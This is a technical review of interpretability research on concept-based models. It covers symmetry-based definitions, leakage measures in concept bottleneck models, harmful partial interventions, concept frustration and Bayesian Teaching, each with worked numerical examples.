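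The equation can also hold for trivial reasons. If τ translates every output as "fine" and the user always answers "fine", the two routes agree for any machine. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* accepts that every function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable way of reasoning. The theory therefore needs further conditions that make checking feasible and exclude uninformative translations.

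In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose three symmetries in addition to inference equivariance, which they also call a symmetry. In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves something important the same. They hypothesise that the four together are enough to define interpretability, and support this with argument, not experiments.

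### Compression, translation and form

One condition, information invariance, makes the table smaller. It requires a compressed description Z of the input X that keeps everything relevant to the output Y. In symbols, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that X adds no information about Y for someone who already knows Z. If ten yes-or-no concepts determine a model's output for a 100-pixel image, the table shrinks from 2¹⁰⁰ rows to 1,024.

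The smaller table covers only the step from concepts to output. The step from pixels to concepts still has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and Barbiero and colleagues noted in their first paper that it needs a separate check. A score named "red" may respond to something other than red in that step, so compression leaves most of the alignment problem unsolved.

Concept-closure invariance deals with translation. The theory defines a concept as a set of names paired with a set of objects. The objects must be exactly those to which all the names apply, and the names must be exactly those that apply to all the objects. Given a black cat, a black hat and a white cat, the name "black" applies to the first two. A translation is sound if it keeps the same objects, so "noir" is a sound French translation of "black", but "chat" is not, because it applies to the two cats.

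A translation can be sound even when the machine's labels are misleading. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* describes a model that classifies digits as even or odd using concepts with Latin names. The concept "unum", which means one, responds to the digit 0, and "nulla" responds to the digit 1. Translating "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one" makes the two routes agree, but anyone who reads the Latin labels will misunderstand the explanation.

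The remaining condition, structural invariance, concerns the form of the rule that connects concepts to output. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model that tends to answer yes when exactly one of two statements is true, and no when neither or both are. A student can reason only with weighted sums of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where each x is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Under any such rule, the scores for "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as the scores for the two cases with exactly one true statement. The model gives low scores to "neither" and "both" and high scores to the other two cases, so no choice of weights can reproduce it. A researcher who can also use a term that counts only when both statements are true can follow the model, so it is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student, although both understand the two statements.

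Knowing the form of a rule also reduces the number of steps needed to check it. If a user knows that an output is a weighted sum of ten yes-or-no concepts, they can determine the whole rule from 11 well-chosen cases instead of the 1,024 rows in the full table. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* presents a proof that a check can take fewer steps than the full input table only if the model has a compressed set of concepts with sound translations. However, the proof assumes that people check row by row, so it does not account for the steps they can skip when they know the rule's form.

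Structural invariance requires only that a suitable rule exist among those the user could reason with. A student might be able to use the right weighted sum but never discover its weights, and the theory does not describe how anyone would learn them.

Many useful models do not follow one simple rule. Barbiero and colleagues suggest that a neural network could choose a simple rule for each input. They compare this to a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works each day, and a light that shows which one. Donald then has to think about only one knob at a time. In a self-driving car, the network would detect an ambulance and also decide how much weight the ambulance should have in the decision to brake. A passenger could follow each decision but could not predict the next one without knowing which weights the network would choose. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* acknowledges this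 problem and suggests making the network choose from a fixed list of rules. People could then inspect the whole list in advance, though they would still have to work out which rule would apply.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn these ideas into a procedure for building models. A designer starts with premises about what a particular user needs to understand a model, turns each premise into a symmetry, and turns each symmetry into a constraint whose violation can be measured. The designer can then penalise violations during training or choose an architecture that rules them out. Different premises lead to different theories.

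The detailed version is for a bounded formal user, which has a fixed vocabulary, a fixed way of giving each word a meaning, and limited time or computing power. This user could be one person, a group or another AI system.

| Premise | Symmetry | Violation to penalise | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses words as the user does | A change that raises the user's score for a concept also raises the model's score | Pairs of objects that the model ranks the wrong way round | A concept score computed from examples that the user has ranked |
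| The output depends only on shared concepts | A change that leaves every concept alone also leaves the output alone | Sensitivity of the output to changes that do not affect the concepts | An output computed from the concept scores alone |
| The user can reason about how the concepts combine | The rule stays the same under the operations that define the user's permitted forms | For a user of weighted sums, any curvature in the rule | A rule limited to the permitted forms |

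Suppose a user ranks three apples as small, medium and large, and the model gives them size scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. The model ranks the medium apple above the large one, which violates the constraint on shared meaning in one of the three pairs. This constraint resembles monotonic concept alignment, but it applies to individual pairs rather than to an average response.

An apple turned upside down is as round and as large as before. If roundness and size are the only shared concepts, turning the apple must not change the output. To measure how far a model departs from this, Barbiero and colleagues compute

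1 − ‖QcᵀQf‖² / r.

Here Qc contains the directions in which small changes to the internal representation change the concepts, Qf contains the directions in which they change the output, and r is the number of directions in Qf. Suppose the representation has two numbers and there is one concept, which depends only on the first. If the output rises by 0.6 for each unit of the first number and by 0.8 for each unit of the second, the violation is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1.

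A user who can handle only weighted sums illustrates the premise about reasoning. If a rule is a weighted sum, averaging its values at equal distances on either side of a point gives its value at that point. The rule c passes this test because the average of c + δ and c − δ is c, but c² fails because the average of (c + δ)² and (c − δ)² is c² + δ². For very small steps, the test requires the second derivative to be zero, so the constraint penalises any curvature.

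The training loss is then

prediction error + λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + λ₃V₃,

where the Vs are the violations of the three constraints and the λs set how heavily each one counts. Barbiero and colleagues also derive the training process from the equations of mechanics, with the model's parameters moving like particles over a landscape of penalties. The result is a form of gradient descent with momentum, which is already a common way to train networks.

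Small simulations compared an unconstrained network with one trained under penalties and one that had the constraints built in. The unconstrained network matched the user's concept scores most closely on average but reversed the order of the most pairs, while the built-in version reversed the fewest. A low average error is therefore poor evidence that a model has preserved the user's ranking. Penalising the network at a single point for depending on anything other than the concepts removed that dependence near that point but not elsewhere. The built-in version depended only on the concepts everywhere.

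Shared meaning is the hardest of the three premises to build in as a constraint, and the only one that concerns what the user means by a word. The proof for that architecture covers only the pairs of examples used to build the concept score. Barbiero and colleagues surveyed existing methods and found none that builds in shared meaning. They list doing so efficiently at scale as an open problem.

### Tests on larger models

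Developers often use vision-language models, which process both images and text, to label concepts without human annotators. To test whether such models preserve the meaning of "red", Barbiero and colleagues made increasingly red copies of an image of a handwritten digit. They measured how closely one model, CLIP, associated each image with the word "red", and asked two others, Moondream2 and a Qwen model, which of two images was redder. All three models' results differed significantly from the true order. For Moondream2 and Qwen, swapping the two images' sides could change the answer.

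The researchers then corrected Moondream2's ranking without retraining the model. They sorted a set of reference images by redness and matched each test image to the reference with the most similar internal representation. This recovered the order perfectly, which suggests that Moondream2 had encoded redness but did not use it properly when answering. The test covers only one concept, and the true order was based on how much red the researchers added. A person might see no difference between two neighbouring shades, so a ranking that departs from this order can still agree with human judgement.

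They next examined chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model generates before its answer. For the model Qwen2.5, the violation of the constraint on output and concepts stayed above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. They conclude that the model's predictions were largely independent of the information in its written reasoning. However, the measure describes how predictions respond to very small internal changes, whereas a model receives its own reasoning as input in whole words. Editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes would test this dependence more directly.

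The result was more favourable for Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs built around named concepts. Barbiero and colleagues studied about 33,000 concepts that the model had learned under supervision. Keeping only the 500 or so most active brought the violation below 0.1. Part of that drop is automatic, because each added concept can only increase the range of changes that the concepts account for. A comparison with 500 arbitrary directions would show how much of the drop comes from the concepts themselves.

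Since 500 concepts are still too many for a person to inspect, they also tried switching off all but 16. The output then depended only on those 16, but the predictions became worse, and they do not recommend this for practical use.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

A model that uses only the user's concepts loses whatever those concepts leave out. Barbiero and colleagues write this as

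I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z).

These are, from right to left, the amounts of information about the correct answer Y in the full representation Z, the concepts C and the interpretable model's prediction Ŷ. The model can lose information when it reduces its representation to concepts, and again when it combines those concepts in a form the user can follow. They nevertheless argue that designers can have both accuracy and interpretability by adding a residual, a second component that supplies the missing information.

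The residual, the part of the model outside the interpretable part, must meet two requirements. The first, isolation, means that it must not affect how the interpretable part learns. If texture is an easy clue to whether something is an apple, a residual trained together with the concepts may learn that clue quickly and leave the interpretable part with little to learn. The designer can prevent this by blocking training signals from the residual to the interpretable part. The second, consistency, means that changing a concept must have the same effect on the full model as on the interpretable part alone.

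Barbiero and colleagues tested this design on language models of 4 to 10 million parameters, which they trained on simple stories. They compared an ordinary model with models that used 623 concepts a program had extracted from the text. The comparison used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text. The concept-only model's perplexity was more than ten times that of the ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and their design had the lowest perplexity of the concept-based models.

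The two requirements also helped preserve the effect of concept interventions. An unrestricted residual reduced the average effect to about a third of its size in the concept-only model, while the new design kept about twice as much of the effect as the unrestricted residual did. In both the concept-only model and the new design, switching on a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of their associated words.

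Accuracy still conflicts with a full explanation in these results. When the researchers switched off the residual in their design, perplexity rose to about the level of the concept-only model, so most of the improvement came from the residual, which the user cannot interpret. Suppose the concepts contribute +1 to the score for "apple" and the residual contributes −3, so the model decides the object is not an apple. Consistency ensures that a user who sets "round" to zero sees the total fall by the expected amount, say 0.5, but nothing in the user's vocabulary explains the −3. The full model breaks the premise that outputs depend only on shared concepts, although Barbiero and colleagues credit their design with satisfying it.

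A narrower version of their claim is convincing. Interpretability need not reduce accuracy when the concepts contain all the relevant information, and Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model for arthritis was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. When concepts are incomplete, a carefully designed residual can restore accuracy without removing the user's control over the concepts, but part of each output remains unexplained.

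### A user built from assumptions

The theory explicitly includes the receiver in its definition of interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues argue that a mathematical definition can be universal if it includes the receiver, in response to the objection that interpretability depends too much on people and tasks to have one. The constraints also give researchers something definite to measure, even in models not designed to be interpretable.

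Someone still has to describe the user, but none of the four papers shows how to find out a real person's vocabulary or reasoning limits. The January 2026 paper says that the structural properties of the user's mental models are "assumed to be given". The first paper takes its limit of about seven variables from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 article on human information processing, which was written long before experiments on how people use concept explanations.

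The worked version of the Standard Interpretable Model does not limit the number of concepts. A weighted sum of 33,000 concepts therefore satisfies the constraint for a user who can reason with weighted sums. Lipton raised the same difficulty about linear models with very many inputs. A designer could add a limit to the premises, but would need evidence about people to set it.

No people took part in the experiments. In the simulation of concept rankings, the "human" scores were random numbers. The true order of redness came from the edited images, and a program chose the concepts for the small language models. The experiments therefore show that researchers can measure and enforce the constraints, but not that satisfying them makes a model easier to understand.

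Barbiero and colleagues describe how claims made under the theory could be refuted. A calculation can refute the claim that a model satisfies a symmetry, and a benchmark can refute the claim that models under some constraint cannot solve a task. User studies could "in principle" refute the claim that a person can predict or correct a model's behaviour on new inputs. They argue that, once a designer has fixed the premises, interpretability is a formal property that does not require a user study. They reserve user studies for choosing the premises and deciding how to present the results.

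This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that most evidence about people can't count against the general theory. If users failed to predict a model that met every constraint, its designer could conclude that the premises were wrong for those users and derive a new theory from different premises. The failure would count against a particular description of the user, and only if the designer had committed to it beforehand.

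The constraints also allow a concept's score to carry information about more than that concept, which alignment as Marconato and colleagues define it rules out. For a yes-or-no concept, the model only has to score every object that has the property above every object that lacks it. It could give "red" a score of 0.9 for red apples, 0.8 for red buses and 0.1 for everything that is not red. This order matches the user's, and an output computed as a weighted sum of such scores would also satisfy the other two constraints. But the score for "red" also distinguishes red apples from red buses, and the output can use that difference.

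## Measurements on annotated data: concepts that carry hidden information

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after, as when a score named "red" also separates red apples from red buses. It is the best-studied way a correctly labelled concept can mislead its reader. Researchers can look for it without recruiting participants, by comparing a model's concept scores with the labels in a dataset.

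### A concept that is always right

Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs. Half the photographs show cats, half show dogs, and every animal has a tail. The model's only concept is "has a tail", which it scores at 0.9 for every cat and 0.8 for every dog. If scores above 0.5 count as "yes", the model is right about the tail every time. Yet a second step that classifies an animal as a cat whenever the score exceeds 0.85, and as a dog otherwise, also gets every species right.

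Someone guessing whether the animal is a cat or a dog faces two equally likely answers, so their uncertainty is one bit. Learning that the animal has a tail doesn't help, because cats and dogs both have one. The score reveals the species, so it carries one bit of information that the words "has a tail" don't convey.

A person who reads "cat, because of the tail" would misunderstand how this model works. If a user corrects a dog's tail score from 0.8 to the true value, 1, the output changes to "cat". Correcting the tail score in every photograph would cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

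*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers that. During training, the model may start to encode the spread in the grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase that information.

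### Early demonstrations

Research on leakage in concept bottleneck models grew quickly from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to examine which parts of an image affected each concept score. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, they showed that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that when scores can take intermediate values, the second step can use those values to learn about other concepts or the final answer.

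Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the leakage in the tail example, but researchers disagree about whether it always does. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, report that Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even with rounded scores, though it was weaker, whereas Parisini and colleagues say that their rounded models have none by construction.

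Part of the disagreement comes from how developers train the model. Suppose the detector finds the tail in every photograph of a cat but misses it in a fifth of the photographs of dogs. A score of 0 then always means "dog", and the rounded score carries about 0.11 bits about the species. A second step trained on the model's own scores can learn this pattern. Parisini and colleagues train the second step of their rounded models separately on the true labels, so it can't learn to exploit the pattern.

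Leakage can also appear only when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Marconato and colleagues discuss an experiment from their earlier GlanceNets paper that used dSprites, a collection of images of simple shapes. Every shape was in the centre of the image during training, but the test shapes were near the top-right and bottom-left borders, and the correct answer depended only on their position. Concepts such as shape and size should have been useless for this task, so any success above chance had to come from position information in the concept scores. The model failed to keep its concepts separate from position when the shapes were off-centre.

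### A definition and its limits

Marconato and colleagues base their definition on this kind of test. They consider an answer Y that depends only on factors outside the named concepts, so clean concepts would be no help in predicting it. Leakage, Λ, is the improvement that the concept scores nevertheless allow:

Λ = max E[log q(Y | concept scores)] − max E[log r(Y)].

Here q is a predictor that uses the scores, r is one that does not, and E averages over the data. Each logarithm is of the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct answer. In the tail example, the best predictor without the score assigns each species a probability of ½, and the base-2 logarithm of ½ is −1. The best predictor with the score assigns the correct species a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. Leakage is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1 bit.

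They also give bounds:

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G; Y).

M stands for the concept scores, G for the factors that determine the answer, and I for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The upper bound means the scores cannot leak more information about the answer than those factors contain. If the model always gives the same image the same scores, Λ equals the lower bound.

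The next step in the argument appears to be a mistake. Marconato and colleagues' 2023 preprint derives I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; G) from the data-processing inequality, which states that information cannot increase along a chain. It concludes that leakage can be zero only if the scores contain no information about G. The journal version repeats this step. But the scores and the answer are connected only through G, and for such a chain the theorem gives the opposite inequality, I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; G).

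A concept can have zero leakage about one answer and still contain more than its name describes, as a small change to the tail example shows. If the score is 0.9 for indoor photographs and 0.8 for outdoor ones, and cats and dogs are equally common in both places, the score doesn't help identify the species, so leakage about the species is zero. But the score still carries a full bit about the background. If a developer reused the concept to predict which animals were strays, that hidden bit could become useful to the model.

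The theorem that aligned concepts have no leakage still holds after this correction. If the scores contain no information about G, the inequality in its usual direction implies that they contain none about Y.

### Measuring leakage in working models

In most bottleneck models, the concepts are supposed to help predict the answer, so a measure of leakage has to subtract the help that the true concepts would give. Researchers proposed several ways to do this in 2025.

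In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measure surplus accuracy, which is how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible with the true concepts. In one of their clothing datasets, the concept "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. If the three are equally common, knowing only that a garment is a top gives one chance in three of naming it. If a model does better using only its "tops" score, that score must carry other information. The measure can't detect such information when the true concepts already determine the answer, because no model can exceed 100% accuracy.

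Makonnen and colleagues instead measure I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the predicted concepts Ĉ provide about the answer Y to someone who already knows the true concepts C. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then comparing how well each predicts the answer. In synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally fell as the leakage did. They also varied with the type of classifier and were sometimes negative, although the true quantity cannot be.

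Parisini and colleagues define two scores. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer. In the tail example, the predicted concept provides one bit, the true concept provides none, and the uncertainty is one bit, so the score is 1, its maximum.

The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts:

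ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

Suppose half of all birds have black wings and, independently, half have a hooked beak. A model correctly scores hooked beaks as 1 and other beaks as 0. For birds with black wings, its "black wings" score is 0.9 if the beak is hooked and 0.8 if it isn't. For other birds, the score is 0.2 if the beak is hooked and 0.1 if it isn't. The wing score is always on the correct side of 0.5, but it also reveals whether the beak is hooked. The wing score has an uncertainty of two bits and shares one bit with the beak score, which gives an interconcept leakage of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

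Because these scores examine concepts one or two at a time, they can miss information spread across several. For example, the "tail" score might contain one hidden yes-or-no fact and the "fur" score another, with the animal being a cat exactly when the two facts differ. Together the two concepts identify the species perfectly, but neither alone gives any information about it, so both leakage scores are zero. Makonnen and colleagues' measure would detect this if the classifiers learned the rule.

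### What the measurements found

Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of coloured 3D shapes, giving the concept labels a tenth as much weight in one as in the other. Both models predicted the concepts and the final answers with 100.0% accuracy. When a program replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, one model's answers remained perfect, while the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. The leakage scores distinguished the two models before the replacement.

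Across eight datasets, models with more concepts-task leakage tended to lose more accuracy when given the true concepts, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84 depending on the dataset. The lowest was on photographs of skin lesions, where leakage accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy loss between models. An older leakage measure correlated less strongly with accuracy loss on most of the datasets, and its correlation on the skin lesion photographs was −0.06.

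The experiments also identified several causes of leakage. Putting more weight on the concept labels generally reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Leakage was higher when the format of a concept left more room for extra information, for example when an unbounded number represented a yes-or-no fact. Removing relevant concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Leakage also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the second step was a weighted sum but the correct rule was more complicated. A weighted sum could not express the rule, so the model distorted the concept scores to compensate. This may explain why interventions on Koh and colleagues' x-ray model helped less when its second step was a weighted sum. Parisini and colleagues did not test that model, but their finding suggests that using a rule people can easily follow may make the concepts untrustworthy.

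Concept embedding models make leakage harder to detect. They represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention selects one of them. Each list can hold much more information than a yes or no. In earlier experiments, removing up to 90% of the annotated bird concepts hardly changed the accuracy of such models, so most of the information they needed must have come from something other than the removed concepts.

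These models often respond well to interventions, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage can cause this. Developers usually train the models with some concepts corrected. A model can then learn to put more information about the answer into whichever list matches the true concept. Correcting the concept selects that list and improves the answer, even if the concept's meaning contributes little to the improvement. The effect appeared in two of five datasets, including the bird dataset. A good response to interventions is therefore weak evidence that a model uses concepts as people do.

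### Labels that already contain the answer

All these measures treat the stored labels as the correct meaning of a concept, which can go wrong, as in the bird data. In the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, a classifier given the true values of the 112 bird attributes could identify all 200 species without error. This would be expected if every bird of a species has the same labels, as in Koh and colleagues' majority-vote version of the data.

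A model that learned such labels perfectly would have no measured leakage, even if it scored "black wings" by recognising the species. The score would mislead someone who expects it to describe the photograph, but the measure treats the species information as part of the concept.

The measures also do not show how much a given amount of leakage matters to a reader. If an interface displays both 0.9 and 0.8 as "tail: yes", nobody can see the difference that determines the answer. If it displays the numbers, the leakage is still one bit, but a regular user might notice that 0.9 goes with cats and predict the model's answers perfectly, while knowing that the number has little to do with tails. Finding out what people understand would require a forward-simulation test, which none of these studies ran.

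### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been too quick to treat leakage as a defect. Concept labels are expensive, and developers cannot always foresee which concepts a task will need. Lists of concepts are therefore usually incomplete: the input contains information about the answer that the concepts lack. Lists generated by foundation models have the same problem, since models that use them tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. A model restricted to an incomplete list is less accurate than it could be, so he concludes that some leakage is often necessary.

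He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. In his notation, each concept's representation has a part that changes when someone corrects the concept, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. Sufficiency requires that the remainders together supply what the concept list leaves out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Localisation requires that the information specific to a concept be in the part that people can correct:

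I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. To encourage both, he adds a training penalty for any error that remains after a program has replaced every predicted concept with its true value.

His main test used the bird images with only 22 concepts. One model was a strict bottleneck whose two steps he trained separately. The other was a hybrid, which added 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 concept scores.

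| | Strict bottleneck | Hybrid with the training penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality of concept predictions (50% is chance) | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Shared with the strict bottleneck: most heavily weighted inputs for each species, out of five | 4.45 (another training run) | 4.31 |

As a program corrected more concepts, the hybrid also gave better answers than the strict bottleneck. Without the penalty, a large hybrid barely responded to corrections, and only about two of its five most heavily weighted inputs matched those of the strict bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid with the penalty should not count as interpretable if the strict bottleneck does. He argues that claims that leakage harms interpretability are often unfalsifiable because they come without a testable definition of interpretability.

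The experiments show that leakage need not prevent useful corrections, but they are less convincing about interpretability. Comparing only the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. If five concepts each had a weight of 1 and the 500 unnamed inputs each had a weight of 0.1, the unnamed inputs could contribute up to 50 points to a species' score and the five concepts only 5. The 22 concepts alone also do not account for the hybrid's advantage of 26 percentage points.

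Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a strict bottleneck cannot fully explain its predictions either. This conflates explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's output. A strict bottleneck's concept scores may not explain why a bird belongs to a species, but unlike the hybrid's, they account for everything in the model's output.

Part of the dispute is about how to define leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the hybrid's unnamed numbers as leakage, while Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt separate channels of this kind. When an accurate "tail" score appears next to a component marked "unexplained", the reader at least knows that something is missing, which they can't know if the "tail" score itself secretly identifies cats. The success of a hybrid therefore supports adding a visible residual more than it supports tolerating hidden information in named concepts.

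His complaint about unfalsifiable claims is fair for much of the literature, but researchers could address it with experiments that use the definitions from concept alignment and forward simulation. For example, they could give people explanations from models with more and less leakage and compare how well those people predict each model's output.

### Corrections that do harm

Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty is based on what happens after every concept has been set to its true value, but a radiologist or birdwatcher will usually correct only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that such a partial correction will help.

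In the x-ray example, where bone spurs have a weight of 0.4 and narrowing has a weight of 0.6, correcting a concept score can make the grade less accurate. Suppose the model also has a residual and tends to miss spurs in blurred images. For a blurred knee with a true spur score of 2 and a narrowing score of 1, the model scores the spur as 0, but the residual has learned to add the missing 0.8. The grade is 0 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which is correct. If a radiologist changes the spur score to 2, the grade rises to 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.2, because the residual still adds 0.8 for the missed spur.

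The proof constructs cases in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency is arbitrarily close to holding, and a correction still increases the error by any chosen amount. For example, if the concept is wrong 1% of the time, sufficiency falls short by only about 0.08 bits. The increase in error can be this large because the proof uses squared error, which has no upper limit. The proof shows that corrections can cause harm, but not how often they do.

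To find out how often corrections do harm, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and had a program correct the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the average error rose above its starting level at some point. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of the relevant information.

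They then added a penalty for any single correction that increases the error, equal to the size of the increase. For example, if correcting one more concept raised the error from 0.60 to 0.65, the penalty would be 0.05. The penalty reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4% and the average worst increase in error from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy hardly changed, at about 78%.

The percentages may overstate the problem, because a sequence counts as harmful even if the error rises only slightly. Without either penalty, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average error by 0.0198, several times the largest increase that remained after partial correction under Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty. These figures are averages over many images and could hide large errors in individual cases. The corrections were also always right and came in random order, whereas people choose which concepts to correct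 and sometimes get them wrong.

The result limits the claim that leakage is benign. Information outside the concept list can make a model more accurate while corrections remain useful, but individual corrections need further training to become reliable. Even then, about half of the correction sequences included some harm.

### When a missing concept changes the others

An incomplete list of concepts can also distort the relationships between those it includes. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But someone who descends below the surface of a round Earth can get closer to both poles at once. The traveller's vocabulary doesn't include depth, so this change in the two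 distances seems contradictory.

The researchers look for such conflicts by comparing a bottleneck's concepts with directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in a foundation model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks another model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. A conflict, which they call concept frustration, exists if

sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ · S₂ⱼ).

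Z₁₂ is the similarity between two known concepts, and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are their similarities to the unnamed direction j. Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.5 to each other, and of −0.6 and −0.7 to a direction that corresponds to depth. The product of −0.6 and −0.7 is 0.42, which has the opposite sign to −0.5, so the three are frustrated, with a strength of 0.42.

Parisini and colleagues use a similarity measure that gives more weight to differences that would change the answer of a separate black-box classifier, especially on inputs where that classifier is unsure. In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, this measure showed more frustration on the round one, while ordinary geometric similarity did not distinguish them. In 600 further synthetic datasets, frustration made bottlenecks less accurate and distorted the correlations between their predicted concepts. For a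 black-box model, the task was no harder than when an equally strong relationship reinforced the known concepts.

Two other experiments used real tasks. The first task was to detect sarcasm in news headlines, using a bottleneck with positive and negative sentiment as its concepts. These tend to exclude each other, but the missing concept, the intensity of the sentiment, goes with both. The second task was to tell gulls from terns, using a bottleneck with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as its concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the original two. The evidence is thin, since each result comes from ten overlapping splits of one dataset and has a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

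The researchers also knew the missing concept in advance and had chosen it because it would produce frustration. Finding an unidentified concept would be harder, because the autoencoder supplies only an unnamed direction that someone would still have to interpret. The comparison also does not include anyone's expectations. The similarity between the two known concepts comes from the trained bottleneck, so the frustration score would be the same for a real traveller who already knew about depth and would see no contradiction.

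## Cognitive models of how people learn from explanations

To predict whether a real traveller would see a contradiction, researchers need to start from what that traveller believes. Cognitive models of explanation therefore specify what a person expects of a machine before an explanation, how the explanation changes that expectation, and what the person should predict afterwards. Researchers can then compare these predictions with the answers real people give.

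### Choosing an explanation for a particular learner

Bayesian Teaching treats an explanation as something a teacher picks for a learner. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write the teacher's choice as

Pₜ(x | Θ) = Pₗ(Θ | x)·P(x) / Σ Pₗ(Θ | x′)·P(x′).

Θ is what the learner should come to believe, x is one possible explanation, and the sum runs over all available explanations. Pₗ(Θ | x) is the probability the learner would give Θ after seeing x. P(x) is the teacher's preference for x on other grounds, such as its length. The teacher therefore favours explanations that would lead this learner to the right belief.

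Suppose a learner wants to know how a classifier recognises camels. She gives a probability of 0.7 to the animal's shape and 0.3 to the background, and the truth is the background. The teacher has two photographs that the classifier labelled "camel". Photograph A shows a camel half hidden by a dune, and photograph B shows a cow on a sandy beach. The learner thinks a classifier that used the background would label A this way with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.5. For a classifier that used shape, she puts the probabilities at 0.4 and 0.1. Bayes' rule gives her new belief in "background":

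- after A: 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46
- after B: 0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68

B is better for teaching, although A is the more likely result if the truth is "background". A teacher with no other preference would choose B about 60% of the time. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) raises the learner's probabilities to the power α, which makes the teacher more selective. With α = 5, the teacher would choose B about 88% of the time. The same paper uses even numbers to illustrate the principle. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit the concept, but a beginner shown three twos would probably conclude that "even numbers" means the number 2.

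The best choice also depends on the learner. The table repeats the calculation for two other people, one of whom suspects that the classifier uses colour. This person thinks a colour-based classifier would label A "camel" with probability 0.2, because the dune hides most of the coat, and B with probability 0.9, because the cow is camel-brown.

| Beliefs at the start | "Background" after A | "Background" after B |
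|---|---|---|
| shape 0.7, background 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| shape 0.9, background 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| shape 0.2, background 0.3, colour 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

The person who is 90% sure of shape still learns more from B than from A, but needs a second example as strong as B before favouring "background". If shape and background are the only candidates, A is never the better choice, whatever the person believes at the start, because B favours "background" by five to one and A by only two to one. B is a bad example for the person who suspects colour, because it mostly confirms that suspicion.

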